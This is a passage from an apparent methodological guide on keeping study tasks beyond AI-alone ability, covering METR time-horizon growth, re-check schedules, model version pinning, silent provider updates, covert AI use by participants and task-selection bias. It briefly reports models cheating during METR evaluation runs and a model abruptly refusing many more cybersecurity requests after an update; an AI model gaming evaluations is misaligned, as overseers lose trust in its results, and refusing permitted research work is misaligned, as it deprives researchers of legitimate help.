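Suppose nine months pass between the check and the last participant. With a doubling time of *d* = 3.6 months, that is 2.5 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 5.7. The table also gives the growth for a doubling time of seven months, which is at the slow end of METR's 2025 estimates.

| Months since the check | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
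|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 9 | 5.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 18 | 32 times | 5.9 times |

The pace of growth in time horizons is fairly well established. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in several ways in a blog post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If the 3.6-month doubling time is equally robust, time horizons grow by a factor of 4.8 to 6.9 in nine months. The time horizons themselves are much less certain. If the human working times were off by as much as two people typically differ, the time horizons would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

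Comparing the two published levels gives a somewhat slower pace. Going from one hour to 27 hours takes about 4.75 doublings, and the two reports were 20 months apart, which works out to one doubling every 4.2 months. At that pace, nine months of growth would be 4.4 times. This is only a rough cross-check, because METR added longer and harder tasks between the two reports.

### Applying the growth rate to a particular task

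Growth of 5.7 times doesn't make the model 5.7 times as likely to solve a study's tasks. Participants in the CentaurEval study had an hour per task, while the best models can now complete half of METR's 27-hour tasks. If study tasks were hard because of their length, no task that fits into a two-hour session would be safe today. Tasks that models still fail must be hard for other reasons, such as needing information that only a person has or containing a mistake that is difficult to notice.

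METR's tasks lack most of these features. They are mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with complete instructions and automatic scoring, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of running tests on it. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting levels, so the growth rate may carry over to another kind of task better than the number of hours does. Whether the growth rate carries over to ambiguous work is uncertain, because the comparison across fields needs tasks with a clear measure of success.

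The November update included some tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models heavily on problems such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

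Success can also vary a great deal within one workplace. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) described how agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, the time horizons extrapolated from METR's trend are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The exact ratios are somewhat uncertain because he uses extrapolated values rather than METR's own measurements, but the direction of the difference agrees with METR's finding about messy tasks.

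Equal growth in time horizon can reflect unequal gains in ability, even on METR's own tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 models on 228 of the tasks. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models, while above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

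For a researcher, then, the figure of 5.7 is a reason to re-check and a poor forecast of what the re-check will find.

### Whether models succeed suddenly or gradually

How often to re-check a task depends on whether models become able to solve it gradually or suddenly. Occasional checks are enough to catch a rise in the success rate from 2% to 5% to 9% in time, but if the rate jumps from 0% to 90% with one release, researchers need to check at that release.

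Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, studied whether AI improves at work across the labor market in sudden jumps on narrow sets of tasks ("crashing waves") or gradually on nearly all tasks ("rising tides"). Experienced workers gave more than 60,000 ratings of the output of 41 models on over 6,000 kinds of text-based tasks. An output counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

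One study found that the best models' success rate on tasks that take people about an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Where models succeeded 60% of the time, their success rate on tasks ten times as long was only about 6.6 percentage points lower.

Their doubling time for task length is 2.7 months, even faster than METR's, despite such modest gains. This is because success hardly falls as tasks get longer, so a small rise in the whole curve moves the point where it crosses 50% to much longer tasks. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues preferred the change in success rates as a measure of progress in an earlier version of the paper. In that version they also fitted the same kind of curve to METR's original data and found it much steeper.

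Both slopes can be turned into a forecast for a study. The curves have the form

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *a* − *b* × log₁₀(task length),

where *p* is the success rate and *b* is the steepness. If the time horizon grows by a factor of *G*, the left side rises by *b* × log₁₀(*G*). For the office tasks *b* is 0.27, and nine months at a doubling time of 2.7 months gives *G* = 10, for a rise of 0.27. For METR's software tasks *b* is 1.08 and *G* is 5.7, for a rise of 0.81.

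| Average success rate at the check | Nine months later, office tasks | Nine months later, software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.5% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% | 36% |
| 50% | 57% | 69% |

The software column matters more for programming and data-analysis studies. Its figures may be too low, because averaging over many models tends to flatten a curve. By this estimate, a set of tasks that just met a 5% limit would be at 10% after nine months.

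These are averages over many tasks, though, and most studies use only a handful, any of which could change much more suddenly than the average. A rise from 5% to 11% could be spread over every task, or come from 6 tasks in 100 that have gone from never solved to always solved. METR found something between the two. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In the extreme case, where the model solves each task either always or never, a task that it never solved at the check would have about a 6% chance of being one that it always solves nine months later. With four such tasks, the chance that the model could now solve at least one would be roughly 22%.

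There are other reasons to doubt that a study's tasks would follow the gradual pattern. The data from Mertens and colleagues end in 2025, and each of their tasks had to fit into a single written prompt, which excluded work with files and software. Tasks chosen because models fail them are also not typical of tasks of the same length. On ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar rules, a single model release raised scores from under 10% to nearly 100%, a jump that no one could have predicted from either column in the table.

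### A schedule of re-checks

Since jumps can come with a single release, fixed dates alone are not enough. Four occasions cover most of the risk.

| When | What to test | What to do if the model solves the task too often |
|---|---|---|
| During design | Every model that participants could use, at its highest settings | Change the task or drop it |
| Shortly before launch | The final wording in the final harness, with every model then available | Make the task harder, use a reserve task, or delay |
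| At each relevant release | The new model in the study's harness | Follow the study's written plan for new models |
| After the last session | The models available on the last day, and the original model again | Report the result, and repeat the analysis without the task |

In the nine-month example, suppose the launch comes three months after the design check. If the tasks are checked only at design, there is 5.7-fold growth between that check and the last session. A second check just before launch reduces the growth since the latest check to 3.2-fold, and checks at new releases reduce it further.

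A release is relevant if it changes what participants can use, such as by adding a new model to the tool's menu, changing the default, offering a higher thinking setting or updating the harness. After the launch of Opus 4.5, Hume lowered Claude's best cycle count from 1,487 to 1,363 through general improvements to the harness, without a new model. Researchers who pin one model version for the whole study have fewer releases to check, but testing newer models still gives them early warning for the next study. Tasks also need re-checking after they are edited.

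The final check should include the original model because its result ought to be the same as before. If its pass rate has risen, something else has changed. Perhaps the provider has updated the service, or someone has posted a solution that an agent with web access can find.

Each re-check should repeat the original test exactly, so that the results are comparable, and then add whatever the new model or harness makes possible. Hume's memory problem passed at the usual setting but failed at a longer one, so repeating only the old test would have missed the failure. For a similar reason, METR tests new models in two steps. It first uses a small set of tasks to find which harness suits the model, then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated or ran out of budget. The process takes METR at least one to two weeks for about 1,000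 runs. A study with four tasks needs far fewer runs, but a researcher who starts the pre-launch check the day before launch will probably not finish in time.

Researchers should write down the rule for dropping a task before the first check. Otherwise they can rerun the check until the result improves, or decide after seeing participants' scores that a task was too easy for the model. The rule should state the limit on the model's score, the number of attempts, the model's settings, how answers are scored, and what happens to a task if the model exceeds the limit.

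Repeated checks need a more tolerant rule than a single check. Requiring 59 failures in a row is sensible when draft tasks are easy to replace. But if a researcher applies that rule four times, even a task that the model solves only 1% of the time will probably fail the check at least once. The table compares this rule with one that drops a task after six or more successes in 60 attempts.

| Model's true success rate | Chance of being dropped in four checks: any success in 59 attempts | Chance of being dropped in four checks: six or more successes in 60 |
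|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | Under 0.1% |
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 28% |
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 96% |
| 20% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The second rule keeps nearly all the tasks that are well beyond AI alone and detects nearly all those that AI alone now solves 10% of the time. Four checks of 60 attempts make 240 attempts per task, which cost about $100 at Liu and Han's figure of about $0.40 per attempt.

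Replacing a task takes longer than re-checking it, so it helps to prepare spare tasks at the start. Even specialists run short of tasks that are hard enough. METR (2026) reported in January that its newly enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do, and by May it was warning that the set could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

### Making a task harder without rewriting it

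A researcher who has no spare tasks may be able to make an existing one harder. *FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 156 computer-science problems designed to allow this. None of the problems has a known best answer that a program can find in practice, and a separate program scores each solution from 0 to 100. In one problem, the solver must pack irregular blocks into the smallest possible rectangle.

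Because the written problem is separate from the test data and the scoring, the benchmark's maintainers can leave the text alone and change the rest. They can:

- allow the solution less time or memory
- test it on larger or more awkward data
- demand a more accurate or faster result
- compare it with a better human solution, or raise the score that counts as good.

The last of these works as follows. In a packing problem with a weight limit and a volume limit, the score is

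100 × (*v* − *v*₀) / (*v*₁ − *v*₀),

where *v* is the value of the items packed, *v*₀ is the value from a simple baseline method and *v*₁ is the value from the best human solution. Scores above 100 count as 100. Suppose *v*₀ is 1,000 and *v*₁ is 2,000. One participant reaches 2,000 and another reaches 2,100, and both score 100. If an expert then finds a solution worth 2,200, their scores become 83 and 92, and the difference between them is visible again. A model that reached 1,740 drops from 74 to 62. It is no worse at the problem than before, so this change removes a ceiling effect without reducing what the model contributes.

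Tighter limits and larger data can make a task too hard for the model again if the difficulty lies in finding a good enough method. Luo and colleagues could make these changes quite easily, because the program that generates their tasks sets quantities such as data size and required performance separately from the story around them. The changes would help much less with their tasks that are hard mainly because of the wording. If a task depends on information that only a person has, changing that information helps more than changing the limits.

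The block-packing problem shows how easily a task's remaining difficulty can disappear. GPT-5 tended to store the blocks as a list of moves, and about 30% of its programs were invalid. When Mang and colleagues added one sentence telling it to keep track of the rectangle as a grid, the share of zero scores fell to about 10%, and nearly 80% of attempts scored between 80 and 85. A participant who supplies that sentence makes a real contribution that a study could measure. But the next model might choose the grid by itself, and larger test data would not make the problem hard again. Mang and colleagues tested models on one-shot attempts without tools, so anyone who borrows a problem from the benchmark should try it with an agent first.

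Harder versions can also be too hard for people. Version 2 of the hiring test began where Opus 4 struggled, and applicants typically spent half of their two hours reading and understanding the problem before they could improve anything. Hume worried that people trying to steer Claude would always be a step behind it. A task that has been made harder therefore needs another small pilot with people as well as another test of the model.

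If the scoring changes after some participants have finished, a researcher can rescore their saved programs with little effort. The new scores are only partly comparable with those of later participants, because the earlier participants were working to the old limits and may have stopped as soon as they met them.

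## Model updates during a study and AI tools participants bring themselves

No model that participants can use should be able to solve the task by itself, and the researcher may control only one of those models. In a supervised room with a network that blocks other AI sites, the task has to be too hard only for the model that the study supplies. Participants at home can open any public model in another window or on a phone, so the task has to be too hard for the strongest of them. During the study, the supplied model may get an update, and a better public model may come out, so a task that was hard enough at the start may not stay that way.

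### Fixing the supplied model

Version pinning means using one exact model version throughout a study. Providers usually offer a model under two kinds of name. An alias such as "gpt-4o" points to whichever version the provider currently recommends, while a snapshot name such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" refers to one dated version. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalog of common mistakes in software that uses language models, lists relying on an alias as one of them, because the software's behavior can change even if nobody edits its code.

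Pinning gives every participant the same treatment and keeps the check on the tasks valid for the supplied model. The main drawback is that the results may describe a model that most people have stopped using by publication. This matters a lot for a study of how much AI helps today, but less for a study of how people look for mistakes in a model's work. Pinning also gives participants a growing reason to cheat as the best public model improves.

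Two biology studies added new models instead. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, participants in the AI group got GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 halfway through their study. They found no significant effect on the results, but only 11% of participants used it, at most about six of 57, which is too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Both studies were meant to measure what novices can do with the best AI available, which is a good reason to add new models.

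### When an update biases a comparison

One expert Paskov and colleagues interviewed was working on a cybersecurity study when the model began refusing many more requests. The expert concluded that the provider had updated the model, and the team could no longer get the earlier version.

According to Paskov and colleagues, a model update during a study can bias the comparison between groups if it affects one group more than the other. If it affects both equally, the comparison can still be fair, but the study then measures the effect of a changing system over a certain period instead of the effect of one model.

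The difference shows in the earlier example of a training course that doubles people's success on the tasks the model fails. Suppose an update halfway through the study raises the share of tasks the model solves alone from 10% to 50%.

| | Success before the update | Success after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28% | 60% |
| Trained | 46% | 70% |

If all the trained participants come before the update and all the untrained ones after it, training appears to lower success by 14 points (46% against 60%). If half of each group comes before the update and half after, trained participants average 58% and untrained ones 44%, so training appears to raise success by 14 points. This second comparison is fair, but the 14 points are an average of an 18-point benefit with the old model and a 10-point benefit with the new one, not the benefit with either model.

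Researchers can protect a study against model updates by spreading each group's sessions evenly over the study period and recording the date and model version of every session. Short studies are less at risk than ones that last months. For longer studies, the experts wanted providers to guarantee fixed versions throughout, label changes to the surrounding system as well as the model, and give researchers access to older snapshots, through a secure environment if necessary. The case for such guarantees is strong because only the provider can keep an old version running.

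### Updates without an announcement

Researchers who pin a model name must trust the provider not to change the model behind it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a paper on publicly undisclosed changes that materially affect a system's behavior, examined the public documentation of nine companies that offer their own models. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but only five document a name that users can pin, and only two publish a central list of the snapshots behind their aliases. DeepSeek has kept the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while moving it through several versions of the model. None of the nine publishes anything that would let an outsider confirm which version is answering.

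*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives some idea of how often models change. The study sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a program can reach a model) for more than four months and looked for shifts in the probabilities models gave to possible next tokens. It found 37 suspected changes, which affected 29 endpoints, about 15% of the total. Of the 37 changes, 34 involved open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host.

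That percentage is a poor forecast for any particular study, because the method detects very small changes that participants might never notice and works only where the provider reveals the probabilities. Faults can also make a model worse without any deliberate update. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports that bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. A researcher who reruns a few of the study's tasks every week should at least notice a large change.

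The harness can also change while the model is pinned. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding agent in March and April 2026. The dates give the following timeline for someone using Claude Opus 4.6 at the default settings.

| Dates in 2026 | Default thinking effort | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| March 4–25 | Medium (previously high) | None |
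| March 26–April 6 | Medium | After an hour's idleness, the agent kept losing its earlier reasoning |
| April 7–9 | High | Same fault |
| April 10–15 | High | None |
| April 16–19 | High | An instruction to keep answers short |

A study that ran during those weeks could have pinned the model and still used five different setups. The second change was a bug that would have given a participant who returned from a long break a more forgetful agent than one who worked straight through. The third lowered scores by 3% on one of Anthropic's tests. None of the changes affected programs that called the model directly. Researchers who give participants a ready-made agent should therefore fix the agent's version too, and set the thinking effort themselves instead of accepting the default.

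### What an outside model can do

None of this affects an AI model that a participant opens in another window. Experimental economists have a similar problem with real-effort tasks, which are short, tedious jobs such as adding numbers. The score is meant to measure how hard a person worked, but many of these experiments now run online without supervision.

Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, tested 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on eight standard tasks of this kind. They sent each model the instructions and a picture of the task, much as a participant could with a screenshot. Each model attempted each task 20 times, and only exactly correct answers counted.

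| Task | All 23 models | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Finding two numbers that sum to 10 | 97.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Decoding letters with a key | 94.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 90.0% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Reading distorted text | 77.4% | 80% | 65% | 100% |
| Copying a string of symbols | 37.0% | 20% | 70% | 75% |
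| Counting zeros in a table | 27.2% | 0% | 35% | 85% |
| Sudoku on a 6 × 6 grid | 25.0% | 0% | 85% | 85% |

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.1 also scored 0% on the Sudokus, so the whole rise came with GPT-5.2. Belotti and colleagues repeated all the tests with four other prompts, some of which promised the model money or told it to act as a human participant. Average accuracy stayed between 68.1% and 68.6%. Across all five prompts, GPT-5 solved none of 100 Sudokus and GPT-5.2 solved 78, so the rise was not luck.

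GPT-5 may still be better at Sudoku than its 0% score suggests. Belotti and colleagues limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, including the model's thinking, and 120 seconds, and marked anything over either limit as wrong. A model that works through a Sudoku step by step could easily run out of tokens before it answers. They attribute the low scores mainly to weaknesses in reasoning, counting and exact copying, but do not report how many answers hit a limit. GPT-5.2 may therefore have scored higher partly because it needed fewer tokens. Participants using an ordinary chat window face no such limit, and a model that can run code could solve the grid with a short program. As with any test that doesn't bring out a model's full ability, low scores here are poor evidence that AI cannot solve the task by itself.

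Belotti and colleagues also compared the cost of the models with a typical payment of $0.25 per correct answer. GPT-5.4, which tied for the highest average accuracy at 82.5%, cost $1.68 for 160 attempts, or about one cent each. At that accuracy, an attempt would earn about 21 cents on average. Even the most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.5, cost only about two cents per attempt. Honest participants also earn $0.25 per correct answer, so the gain from cheating is the time saved, which the study didn't measure. The models are too cheap for their price to deter anyone, but the comparison can't be used to estimate how many people will cheat.

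Someone who picked the best model for each task would average 93.1%. This figure is slightly too high because it uses the same 20 attempts to choose the model and to score it. For example, GPT-5.2 scored 85% on Sudokus in those attempts but 76% over the other four prompts. Few participants would know which model to pick, but they can all try two or three.

Belotti and colleagues recommend that researchers who worry about cheating use perceptual tasks, such as counting zeros, rather than arithmetic. Their results suggest this advice won't last. Gemini 3.1 Pro already counted the zeros correctly 85% of the time, and the newest model they tested dates from March 2026.

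### AI use in the no-AI group

The pilots for Anthropic's trial of coding skills, which Shen and Tamkin (2026) describe in full in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, show more clearly how many people cheat. The trial tested whether programmers learn less about a new tool when AI helps them use it. The 52 participants had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two small programming tasks with it, and half of them had an AI assistant in a side panel. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

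The assistant ran on GPT-4o, had access to the participant's code, and could write complete, correct solutions to both tasks on request. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The two groups spent about the same time on the tasks. Of the 25 AI users with available screen recordings, 16 asked the assistant to generate code, and most asked it for explanations.

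The trial studied learning, so it needed a group that worked without AI, though it didn't need tasks that the model would fail. The first pilot had 39 participants, and 35% of those in the no-AI group used AI anyway. The records showed them copying the instructions and pasting in code. The second pilot had 107 participants and much stricter warnings, but about 25% of the no-AI group still used AI. If half of each pilot was in that group, these figures are roughly 7 of 20 people and 13 of 53. The drop could easily be chance, so there is no good evidence that the stricter warnings helped.

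Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform that allowed screen recording. In two pilots of 20 people each, the recordings showed nobody in the no-AI group using AI. They changed the platform and added the recordings at the same time, so it isn't clear which made the difference. The two no-AI groups had about 20 people combined, so the true rate of AI use could plausibly still be as high as 14%.

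Rates like those in the first two pilots can seriously distort a study's results. Suppose a quarter of the no-AI group uses AI on the programming tasks and then does as badly on the quiz as the AI group. The expected difference between the groups shrinks from 17 points to about 13, and a study needs about 1.8 times as many people to detect it. At 35%, the difference is 11 points and the study needs 2.4 times as many. But if only the no-AI group used AI on the quiz itself, their scores would rise and AI would look more harmful to learning than it is.

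### Comparing the remedies

Researchers have several ways to prevent or detect forbidden AI use, and each leaves a different gap.

| Remedy | Where researchers used it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised sessions | The eight-week biology trial | Help between sessions |
| Blocked sites on study devices | The same trial | Tools that are not yet on the list, and participants' own devices |
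| Logging on the study's platform | Zhang and colleagues | Any tool outside the platform |
| Screen recording | Shen and Tamkin | A phone or second computer |
| Questions afterwards | The biology trial | People who don't admit it |

The biology trial combined most of these measures. Participants worked in a laboratory on laptops and phones that the researchers provided, and the two groups used separate rooms. Firewalls blocked email, messaging and every AI tool the researchers knew of, including the AI summaries in search engines. Software logged what participants did on the devices. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the no-AI group said in an exit survey that they had occasionally used AI to help with the study. Excluding them didn't change any conclusion. The true number may be higher, since people had little to gain by admitting they had used AI.

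Several experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues thought that incentives deserve as much attention as monitoring. One proposal is an amnesty period after the study, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty and researchers can exclude their data. Participants are more likely to answer honestly if they know they will be paid either way. Another approach is to remove the reason for cheating. Zhang and colleagues could not rule out AI use outside their platform, but most of the people doing the written tasks were staff who worked in person for an hourly wage, with no bonus for good answers. However, people with nothing to gain from a good answer may also try less hard.

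For experiments with many short rounds, Belotti and colleagues suggest checking the scores for signs of AI use. People usually improve with practice or get tired, and they respond to higher pay, while a model's accuracy stays flat. This check won't work when each person does one long task, and it would probably miss someone who uses AI for only a few rounds.

A ban on AI can distort a study even if everyone obeys it. METR (2026) began an experiment in August 2025 in which 57 software developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The missing tasks were probably those on which AI helps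 most, so METR believes its results understate AI's benefit. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, to get more people to comply.

A study that gives everyone AI can let participants use whatever AI tools they like instead of banning outside ones. The researcher then has to record which tools each person used and check whether the strongest of them can solve the tasks by itself.

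## How choosing tasks the model fails changes what a study finds

A study that uses only tasks the model fails leaves out the work AI helps with most. Its tasks therefore don't represent the work people do with AI, and its results may not apply well to an ordinary working week.

### What the missing tasks do to an average

Suppose AI cuts working time by 50% on the tasks it handles well and by 5% on everything else. Without AI, the tasks it handles well would take up 70% of people's time. The average saving is then

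0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 5% = 36.5%.

A study of only the hard tasks would report a time saving of 5%. Both that figure and 36.5% are correct, but a manager who asks how much time AI saves needs the 36.5%.

The 70% has to be a share of time, not of tasks. If the tasks AI handles well are 70% of all tasks but fill only 40% of the time, the average saving drops to 23%. A researcher who has studied only hard tasks can't calculate the average, because that also requires knowing the saving on the other tasks and how much time people spend on them.

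A series of such studies can also make it seem that AI has stopped improving when it hasn't. Suppose a better model handles 90% of the work well, which raises the average saving to 45.5%. Researchers who replace every task the new model can do with one it fails may well find a saving of 5% again.

Researchers usually defend choosing tasks the model fails by saying that they are studying what people contribute, not how much time AI saves. This defense works when the conclusions are about people and cover only work the model can't finish. If trained participants solve more of the hard tasks than untrained ones, the training helped with work that still needs a person. But the same result doesn't support the claim that AI is of little use to programmers.

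The defense also fails if hard tasks reward a different skill from ordinary work. For example, two people might answer questions with a model that is right 90% of the time. One accepts all of its answers, while the other ignores it and is right 80% of the time on any kind of question.

| | Ordinary questions | Only questions the model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 90% | 0% |
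| Ignores the model | 80% | 80% |

A study that used only tasks the model gets wrong would rank the second person far ahead, although the first gets more answers right at work and probably finishes sooner. Including some tasks the model gets right would reveal the problem.

### A task designed to mislead GPT-4

A well-known experiment from 2023, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), used both kinds of task. The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short guide to prompting it.

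About half of the consultants had 18 small assignments on launching a new shoe, such as proposing ideas and drafting a press release. Pretests had confirmed that GPT-4 could do useful work on these with simple prompts. The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet for this case looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed the right answer.

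The researchers wanted a case that consultants could not solve by pasting the instructions into GPT-4, and they revised both sets of tasks over several rounds of pretests. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, recalls in *Centaurs and Cyborgs* that such a case was hard to design because GPT-4 was so capable. They eventually found one that GPT-4 answered wrongly but convincingly.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting guide |
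|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe assignments: quality out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Brand case: coherence of the argument out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe assignments, AI users completed 12.2% more of the work and were 25.1% faster than people without AI. On the brand case, they were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Running only one half of the experiment would have given a misleading picture of AI's effect.

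People who received the prompting guide did slightly better on the shoe assignments than those with GPT-4 alone, but worse on the brand case. The gap on the brand case could be chance (*p* = 0.08). Still, researchers studying training who used only one kind of task could have reached opposite conclusions about whether the guide helped, depending on which kind they chose.

The scoring method also mattered. Graders who did not know the right answer rated the AI users' arguments as more coherent, including the arguments for the wrong brand. If the researchers had scored only the writing, AI would have looked helpful on a task they had designed so that it would fail.

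Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a summary of the experiment, attributes the consultants' wrong conclusions to over-reliance on GPT-4, whose analysis they trusted and followed. The shorter working times fit that explanation, but the researchers did not test it directly, because they did not separately vary how much people relied on GPT-4.

The summary also reports that on the shoe assignments, AI users who had scored in the lower half on an earlier task improved by 31%, compared with 11% for the upper half. Some of that difference would probably appear without AI, because people who score low partly through bad luck tend to do better next time. Similarly, an agent that retries benchmark items it once failed solves some of them.

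### What has changed since GPT-4

The consultants used the version of GPT-4 available at the end of April 2023, and the article appeared in a journal almost three years later. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that they had only one task beyond the model's abilities, and that a new model could solve any such task. The 19-point drop therefore comes from one task and one old model. It shows that a convincing wrong answer can make experts do worse, but not how often this happens at work.

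Models have since become much better at similar material. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested them on 615 questions from 238 business-school cases. The best models earned more than 87% of the available credit, and one family of models gained about 23 percentage points in two years.

This makes it likely that a current model would do better on the brand case, but the benchmark is not a rerun of that case. The consultants' recommendations were graded only as right or wrong. The benchmark gives partial credit, so a model can earn most of the points for an analysis that ends in the wrong recommendation.

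The same results include at most 43 questions, fewer than 7% of the total, that every leading model got wrong. A study that used only these questions would cover a small and possibly unrepresentative part of business analysis.

### When participants leave out the tasks AI does well

A study can lose the easy tasks even if the researchers want to keep them. This happened in a METR experiment in which software developers chose their own tasks. METR had already run a study with the same design from February to June 2025, with experienced open-source developers. In that first study, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

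In the second study, which used newer tools, METR estimated that the ten developers who had also taken part in the first study took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, mainly because some developers stayed out of the study and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks. One developer described avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

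The earlier example shows what this does to an average. If developers hold back half of the work that AI handles well, 35 of the original 70 hours remain, along with the other 30. The measured saving becomes

(35 × 50% + 30 × 5%) / 65 = 29.2%,

instead of 36.5%. If they hold back all of it, the study reports 5%, the same as a study that deliberately chose hard tasks.

Several other problems made the estimates harder to interpret:

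- METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to give up AI.
- Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting the time for each task. Someone who supervises two agents for an hour might record an hour for each, which counts the same hour twice.
- Some developers wrote different amounts of tests and documentation with and without AI, so the two conditions did not always produce the same work.

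METR believes developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of the increase. The ten returning developers may also differ from the rest of the original group, so the change from 19% slower to 18% faster is not a reliable measure of progress.

One of METR's ideas for future work is to give developers fixed tasks. This would stop developers from holding tasks back, but the researchers would have to choose the tasks, and in the example their choice could produce any answer from 5% to 50%. It would be fairer to draw tasks at random from a record of work people have done, before trying a model on any of them. The researchers could then test the model alone on each task and report results separately for the tasks it can and can't finish. They would get the average saving as well as evidence about what people contribute.

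### Questions that outlast the model's failures

When a better model can do a study's tasks, researchers can replace the tasks, make them harder, or keep them and ask a different question.

| Approach | Question it answers | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Report the model alone as a third result | Do people improve on what the model would have done? | How well do they understand the work? |
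| Score understanding and checking | Can people explain the work and find its mistakes? | Is the work faster or better with AI? |
| Time people on tasks the model can do | How much time does AI save on such tasks? | Who is more skilled at using AI? |
| Compare people using successive models | What does the newer model add? | What does AI add compared with no AI? |

#### Reporting the model alone

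The biology study by Zhang and colleagues shows why the third result matters. Novices' adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them, which is a large increase. The study's headline finding, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, is a ratio of odds.

On the molecular-biology test, the assisted novices scored 0.253, experts without AI scored 0.325, and the models alone scored 0.492. The novices had access to models that outscored the experts, but a reader who saw only the two human scores might conclude that AI had brought beginners most of the way to expert level. The models also did better alone on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, by 0.605 to 0.422.

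The assisted novices' lead over the models on Humanity's Last Exam may come partly from better access to information. A few participants found the exam's questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. Participants could also search the web and consult several models over a long session, while each model working alone answered from a single prompt.

As models approach a perfect score, this method becomes better at detecting harm than benefit. If the model alone gets 95% of tasks right, a person can add at most 5 percentage points but can lose many more by rejecting good answers.

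#### Scoring understanding and checking

Researchers can also score what the agent can't supply. Ma and colleagues graded validity and understanding separately from completeness, and in the web-game study, researchers asked students about their own code. Participants have to answer such questions without AI, because otherwise the model can supply the understanding too.

To measure how well people check AI work, researchers can give everyone the same prepared work, some of it correct and some of it faulty. They need to count both how often people accept faulty work and how often they reject correct work. Suppose ten of 20 analyses contain a mistake. A participant who rejects all 20 catches every mistake but also rejects ten good analyses. Someone who catches seven mistakes and rejects one good analysis is a much more useful colleague. If the researchers had used only faulty analyses, the first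 participant would have scored higher.

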